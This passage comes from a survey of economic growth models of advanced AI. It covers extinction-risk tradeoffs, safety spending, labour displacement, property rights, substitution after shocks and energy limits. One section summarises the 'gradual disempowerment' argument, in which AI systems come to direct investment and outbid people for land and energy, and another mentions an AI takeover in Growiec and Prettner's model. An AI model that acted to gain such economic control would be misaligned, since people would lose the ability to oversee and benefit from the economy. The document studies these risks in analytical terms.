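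In the March 2025 version, however, these results conflict with Jones's figures. He values eliminating the removable risk at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 per cent of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. The model seems to compare the safety gained over ten years with the consumption lost in a single year. If the cost of all ten years is counted, optimal spending in the baseline is zero. The averages from the simulations must be too high for the same reason.

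With the cost corrected and the other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the best level of spending is about 8 per cent of GDP. Counting one future generation as Jones does would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP even at the baseline risk.

Even if optimal safety spending in the model were zero, that would be a poor reason to spend nothing, because the model has no cheap precautions. In the model, the first billion dollars reduces the risk by hardly more than the hundredth billion. If a few inexpensive measures worked unusually well, they would be worth buying even at a low risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, about a millionth of its output, though they consider this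 a large underestimate of all the effort that goes into safety.

### The size of the risk

None of these models can estimate the chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner list guesses ranging from below 0.01 per cent (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95 per cent (the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

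Someone who accepted the 10 per cent figure and a θ of 2 would reject the AI in Jones's model if it brought only 10 per cent growth, since the limit is 4.9 per cent. They would accept it if it also halved the death rate, which raises the limit to 29 per cent. The models can show how a decision follows from a person's beliefs about risk and benefits, but they can't be used to choose between LeCun's beliefs and Yudkowsky's.

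An overall estimate of extinction risk can also be the wrong one to use. As Jones points out, the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. Suppose such an AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and only this kind could cause extinction. An overall risk of 5 per cent then means a risk of 10 per cent if the AI arrives. People should weigh the 10 per cent against its benefits.

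### Future generations

The discount rate largely determines how much the distant future counts. At a rate of 3 per cent and θ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for 30 per cent growth, as long as extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. If θ were 1, a delay of 42 years would be enough. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the discount rate.

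Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at θ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer as well. This increase depends on assuming that nobody could ever get those longer lives more safely.

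People also disagree about whether extinction is worse than the individual deaths it involves. Jones's models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Those who would rather lose a tenth of humanity than run a 10 per cent risk of losing all of it should accept less extinction risk than his models allow.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments can act without settling such questions, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also warn that democratic governments could not base policy on giving overwhelming weight to future people, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from those alive today. In the corrected version of Jones's baseline, the selfish case still depends on the size of the risk and on what spending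 can achieve.

### Who decides and who bears the risk

No planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses will decide whether to deploy AI, though such a planner is a useful benchmark. If a company's decision adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and each life is valued at $10 million, the added risk costs 340 million Americans $3.4 trillion. If the company has 10,000 owners and employees, their share is $100 million, so a profit of $1 billion would make the decision look worthwhile to them. Jones calls the effects of AI companies on other people "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

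Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or chief executives may make the decision for everyone. They suspect that such people are unusually willing to take risks, and that even cautious ones might go ahead for fear of losing to a rival.

The people exposed to the risk would also disagree with one another about how much to accept. With θ = 2 and the earlier value of life, someone at the American average would accept a 14 per cent risk of death for infinite consumption. Someone with twice the average would accept 7 per cent, and someone with a quarter of it would accept 57 per cent. The calculation gives life no value below one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, though many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. An estimate based on what Americans pay for safety is therefore weak grounds for deciding how much extinction risk everyone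 should bear.

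## Which assumptions fail in a catastrophe

Models that weigh growth against extinction add the possibility of everyone's death to otherwise unchanged growth equations. A catastrophe that people survive could also invalidate those equations, which assume that people consume what the economy produces, the law protects owners, displaced workers find other jobs, and nobody destroys much capital or knowledge. The explosive versions also assume that output can grow without limit.

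### Output that people don't consume

In the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, as in most growth models, output has two uses:

Y = C + I

C is consumption and I is investment, which adds to the capital stock. Only investment affects later production. Once machines do all the work, nothing in the equations depends on people consuming anything.

The fully automated economy described earlier, Y = A · K, grew by 7 per cent a year at first, with people saving 20 per cent of output and consuming the rest. If machines directed the capital and invested all the output, it would initially grow by 47 per cent a year. The equations for explosive growth would still hold if people got nothing, and their loss would appear only as a higher saving rate.

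*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any sudden AI takeover. The economy mostly serves people because they do most of the buying and much of the work. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour has earned about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI did the work, people would lose the earnings that pay for their spending. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would also lose business to companies that let AI decide faster. Investment could increasingly go to computing infrastructure for AI operations, and GDP would keep growing.

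Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a situation in which people stay rich but lose influence. Suppose that people's consumption starts at 80 per cent of output and grows by 2 per cent a year, while output grows by 30 per cent a year. After twenty years people consume 49 per cent more than before, but their share of output has fallen to 0.6 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, since buyers with 0.6 per cent of the spending have little influence on the price of farmland.

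The argument is mostly conceptual. The paper's simple simulation of automation shows wages rising and then collapsing before machines have taken over every task, but it doesn't model who controls the capital. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted during gradual disempowerment. That is a strong assumption, because mass loss of income could cause enough unrest to interrupt investment.

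Among growth models, Growiec and Prettner's comes closest to this case, because in it AI takes over the main decisions when growth is fastest. But they weigh the harm of extinction or something close to it, and don't model people who survive with a shrinking share of output.

### Owners, contracts and the state

In growth models with competitive markets, each input earns its marginal product, the amount by which output would fall if one unit of it were missing. This requires courts that enforce contracts and governments that protect property. Most people could earn a living under weak property rights as long as employers needed their labour, but they would depend entirely on those rights if their income came from owning machines.

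Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what happens to wages when AI can do any job given enough computing power, which he calls compute. In his model, compute grows without bound, and machines eventually do all the work that growth requires. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute it would take to do everything that workers do. A is output per unit of compute, which is constant in this version. Workers and computers now simply add to one another, so each worker earns the value of the compute that she saves. Her wage stays positive but stops rising with output. Labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), falls towards zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe this as growth decoupled from human labour.

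Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all of today's computers together at 10^21. At the lower figure, 8 billion human brains together perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second. Computing capacity would therefore have to grow 80,000-fold for labour's share to fall to half, and another thousandfold for it to fall to 0.1 per cent.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their pre-AI level. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, moving workers into the zone can't raise total output, so they must already earn at least what they would produce there. He concedes that the proof fails if production needs another finite resource, such as land, because the zone would compete with the AI economy for it. Wages and land rents together would still rise, and he notes that people own the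 land just as they own their labour.

That is less reassuring for people without land. If AI changes an economy's total wages from 70 to 40 and its total rent from 30 to 90, total income rises by 30 per cent, but people who live on wages alone lose 43 per cent of their income on average. Landowners gain only as long as the state protects their titles.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would share the gains from AI with their citizens. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate them and keep their support. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out the returns, but either would require a willing government.

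Jones points out that rich countries already redistribute a lot and would have far more to redistribute. If output rose a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the economy produces today. Governments could then afford to support everyone, but they might choose not to. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent, because democracies pay them although most no longer work. But governments built those pension systems while they depended on working citizens, many of whom expected to retire themselves.

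Weak property rights would also reduce growth. In the Aghion-Howitt model, a yearly risk that someone seizes the incumbent's profit has the same effect as a risk of copying. Restrepo's model has no government that could stop protecting property, so it can't show when property rights would weaken.

### Displaced workers with nowhere to go

When a firm in the Aghion-Howitt model loses its market, its owners lose the firm's entire value, but its workers immediately have jobs elsewhere, so society loses no labour.

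Earlier machines fitted this picture fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, note that these machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI could take over the complex work too.

This would change who bears the losses from business stealing. In the earlier example, the incumbent's wage bill and profit are each a quarter of output. Suppose a new firm displaces it with an identical product, made by machines that cost nothing. If the former workers find equally productive jobs, society gains whatever they produce there. If they find no work, output stays the same while profit doubles to half of output, because the new firm now collects what used to be wages. Firms would then have a stronger incentive to innovate even when the innovation added nothing to output.

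Restrepo partly relaxes the assumption by limiting each worker to the tasks that suit her skills. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, workers move to their remaining tasks and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as an algorithm can do it, and some wages drop suddenly. Suppose an electrician earns $80,000 a year because no machine can do her work. Once a machine can do it with $20,000 of compute and energy a year, her wage immediately falls to $20,000.

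In Restrepo's model, she can always find work at that wage. But the model doesn't include a minimum income for survival. If AI companies were bidding for the same land, $20,000 might not cover food and rent, and some people couldn't survive on their wages even though labour would still have a positive price.

### Destroyed capital and lost knowledge

In most growth models, capital wears out at a steady rate, often about 5 per cent a year. In the idea production function, the stock of ideas can't shrink, because the number of new ideas is never negative. A war or an engineered pandemic could violate both assumptions.

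The standard equations predict a fairly easy recovery. If capital has a weight of one third, destroying half of it cuts output by 21 per cent. Each remaining unit of capital then produces 59 per cent more, so investment earns a higher return. An economy that would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year makes up half of the loss in about thirteen years. In a fully automated economy, losing half of the capital halves output, but growth of 30 per cent a year restores the old level in less than three years.

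These results assume that capital is a single substance and that everything else stays intact. If a pandemic killed 90 per cent of researchers, new ideas would arrive at a tenth of the previous rate (with λ = 1), and people might also forget how to use some of the old ones. An economy could rebuild its factories quickly only if it still had its engineers and suppliers.

Models that include catastrophic risk mostly leave out these partial losses. Jones models extinction, as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and extinction leaves no economy to rebuild. Acemoglu and Lensman allow for smaller damage, but they study how fast to adopt a technology, not how an economy recovers.

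### Weak links and the speed of harm

A real disaster is more likely to destroy particular things than an equal part of everything. Jones argues that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up its risks, because breaking a single link can do great damage. The abstract of his published essay gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab (reprinted in Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). In his February slides, Jones also lists supply chains during Covid-19 and the ASML machines that manufacture computer chips.

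The CES function can show how large the difference might be. The following arithmetic is this reference's own. Take a task that accounts for 2 per cent of output, roughly the share of software. If its supply changes to x times the present level and everything else stays the same, then at σ = 0.5

new Y / old Y = 1 / (0.02/x + 0.98)

| Supply of the task | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.9 |
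|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | +0.9% | +2% | +20% |
| Falls by 50% | −3% | −2% | −1% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% | −15% | −5% |
| Falls by 99% | −95% | −66% | −11% |

At σ = 0.5, halving the task's supply lowers output by about as much as an infinite supply would raise it. Losing 99 per cent of the supply cuts output by two thirds. The task's 2 per cent share reflects how cheap it is while it is plentiful, so the share is a poor guide to how much output would fall if the task became scarce.

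The asymmetry depends on a low σ. At σ = 0.9, an infinite supply of one task raises output more than a 99 per cent loss of it lowers output. Someone who expects slow growth because tasks are strong complements should therefore also expect severe damage when one of them fails.

A 75-year delay before explosive growth applies only to AI's benefits. This weakens the argument, reported in Princeton's (2026) notes on Jones and Tonetti's February talk, that such a delay may give humanity time to solve its problems, including AI's existential risks.

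AI could also make weak links stronger, for example by finding flaws in banking software before attackers do. The table can't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more. The main objection to the table is that it assumes nobody responds to the loss.

### Substitution after a shock

When something essential becomes scarce, people respond by moving workers and equipment into producing it. Suppose the same task becomes 90 per cent less productive. At σ = 0.5, output falls by 8 per cent if workers and equipment can move into the task from the rest of the economy, and by 15 per cent if they can't. If productivity falls by 99 per cent, the losses are 28 and 66 per cent. Even when they can move, the loss is much larger than the 4 per cent gain from infinite productivity in the task.

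Russia cut off Germany's gas in the summer of 2022. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares what followed with the forecasts. Gas had supplied 27 per cent of Germany's primary energy in 2021, and 55 per cent of that gas came from Russia, so Russian gas had supplied about 15 per cent of the country's primary energy. Some people had predicted economic collapse, while Moll and colleagues had predicted in March 2022 that the costs would be "substantial but manageable".

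The German economy did not collapse. According to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023), it was at least as robust as predicted. GDP fell only mildly, although workers suffered their largest fall in real wages since 1950.

Moll and colleagues conclude that a whole economy can substitute more easily than its separate parts. A glassworks may be unable to run without gas, but its customers can buy glass from abroad. Germany also replaced much of the gas itself, and *The Power of Substitution* lists gas imports from other countries as one of the two main ways it adjusted.

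Suppose an economy loses 55 per cent of an input that accounts for 2 per cent of output. Output falls by 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 but by 31 per cent at σ = 0.1, so the choice of σ can determine whether a forecast shows a mild recession or a collapse. If imports reduce the loss of the input to 20 per cent, output falls by only about 1 per cent even at σ = 0.1. Germany's mild recession is therefore weaker evidence for a high σ than it first appears.

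Moll and colleagues were also judging their own forecast, though the absence of a collapse is hard to dispute. The larger problem is applying the result to a global catastrophe. When Russia cut off its gas, Germany could buy from other countries, and its banks and courts kept working. If a disaster hit every country at once, nobody would have spare supplies to sell.

Substitution also depends on prices. A high price gives buyers a reason to use less of something and suppliers a reason to provide more. An attack on the financial system could stop people from paying one another, which would disable the mechanism that helped Germany adapt. Jones's example of a hacked financial system is therefore one of the cases to which the German evidence applies least.

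### Infinite output and finite energy

If a model predicts infinite output on a certain date, that date only marks where the model stops applying. The simplest equations for explosive growth include only ideas and capital, so they contain no resource that can run out.

Restrepo gets rapid growth without a singularity. When AI does research as well as production, output in his model grows in the long run at

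g_Q · (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute and β equals 1 − φ. With φ at −2 and compute growing by 30 per cent a year, output grows by 40 per cent. He concludes that output could explode only if compute did. But his model takes the growth of compute as given. If the economy could freely turn output into more computers, growth would meet the earlier condition for an explosion, because machines would do all the work in production. The absence of a singularity therefore depends on what limits the supply of computers.

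Compute can't grow without bound. Restrepo cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 operations a second, or 10^33 times the present level, which would take about 290 years at 30 per cent growth a year. This limit doesn't undermine his results, which only require compute to become very large.

Energy could become scarce much sooner. If output grew by 30 per cent a year, the thousandfold increase in energy that Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible would be used up in 26 years, or in 44 years if the energy needed per unit of output fell by 10 per cent a year.

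The effect on output depends on how well machines and ideas can make up for scarce resources. Suppose that resources earn 5 per cent of income, about the upper end of what Trammell and Korinek report. These are the ceilings on output with unlimited machines and ideas:

| Supply of natural resources | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 3.6 times present output | 20 times | none |
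| 1,000 times today's | 3,600 times | 20,000 times | none |

Even the lowest ceiling would allow several years of explosive growth, but not a singularity. Setting σ = 1 in the equations means assuming that a tiny amount of energy can support any amount of production.

People would also reach physical limits before machines did. If an economy used all the sunlight that reaches Earth, none would be left for crops. Producing that much energy from fusion instead would heat the Earth dangerously. Absolute disempowerment, in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, could therefore begin while output could still grow substantially.

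### Wrong forecasts and missing outcomes

When one of these assumptions fails, some of a model's predictions become wrong, while other consequences lie outside anything it was built to predict.

| Assumption that fails | Predictions that become wrong | Outcomes that growth models usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| People consume the output | Possibly none, since output can keep growing | Whether people control what the economy produces |
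| The law protects owners | Who receives income, and how much firms invest | Why a state would stop protecting its citizens |
| Displaced workers find other jobs | Wages and employment | Whether people can live on what they earn |
| Capital and ideas survive | The level of output and the speed of recovery | How likely an attack or a war is |
| Output can grow without limit | The singularity and the years just before it | Who gets scarce land and energy |

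Jones and Tonetti's model can't predict a cyberattack and wasn't meant to, so their slow-growth forecast is not evidence that the next few decades are safe.

Allowing for such an attack could change a growth forecast considerably. If each year brought a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing 99 per cent of the task in the earlier example, with σ at 0.5 and no substitution, expected annual growth would be about 0.7 percentage points lower, a third of America's usual 2 per cent. Economists can use growth theory to estimate the size of the loss, but they need the probability of an attack from people who study attacks.
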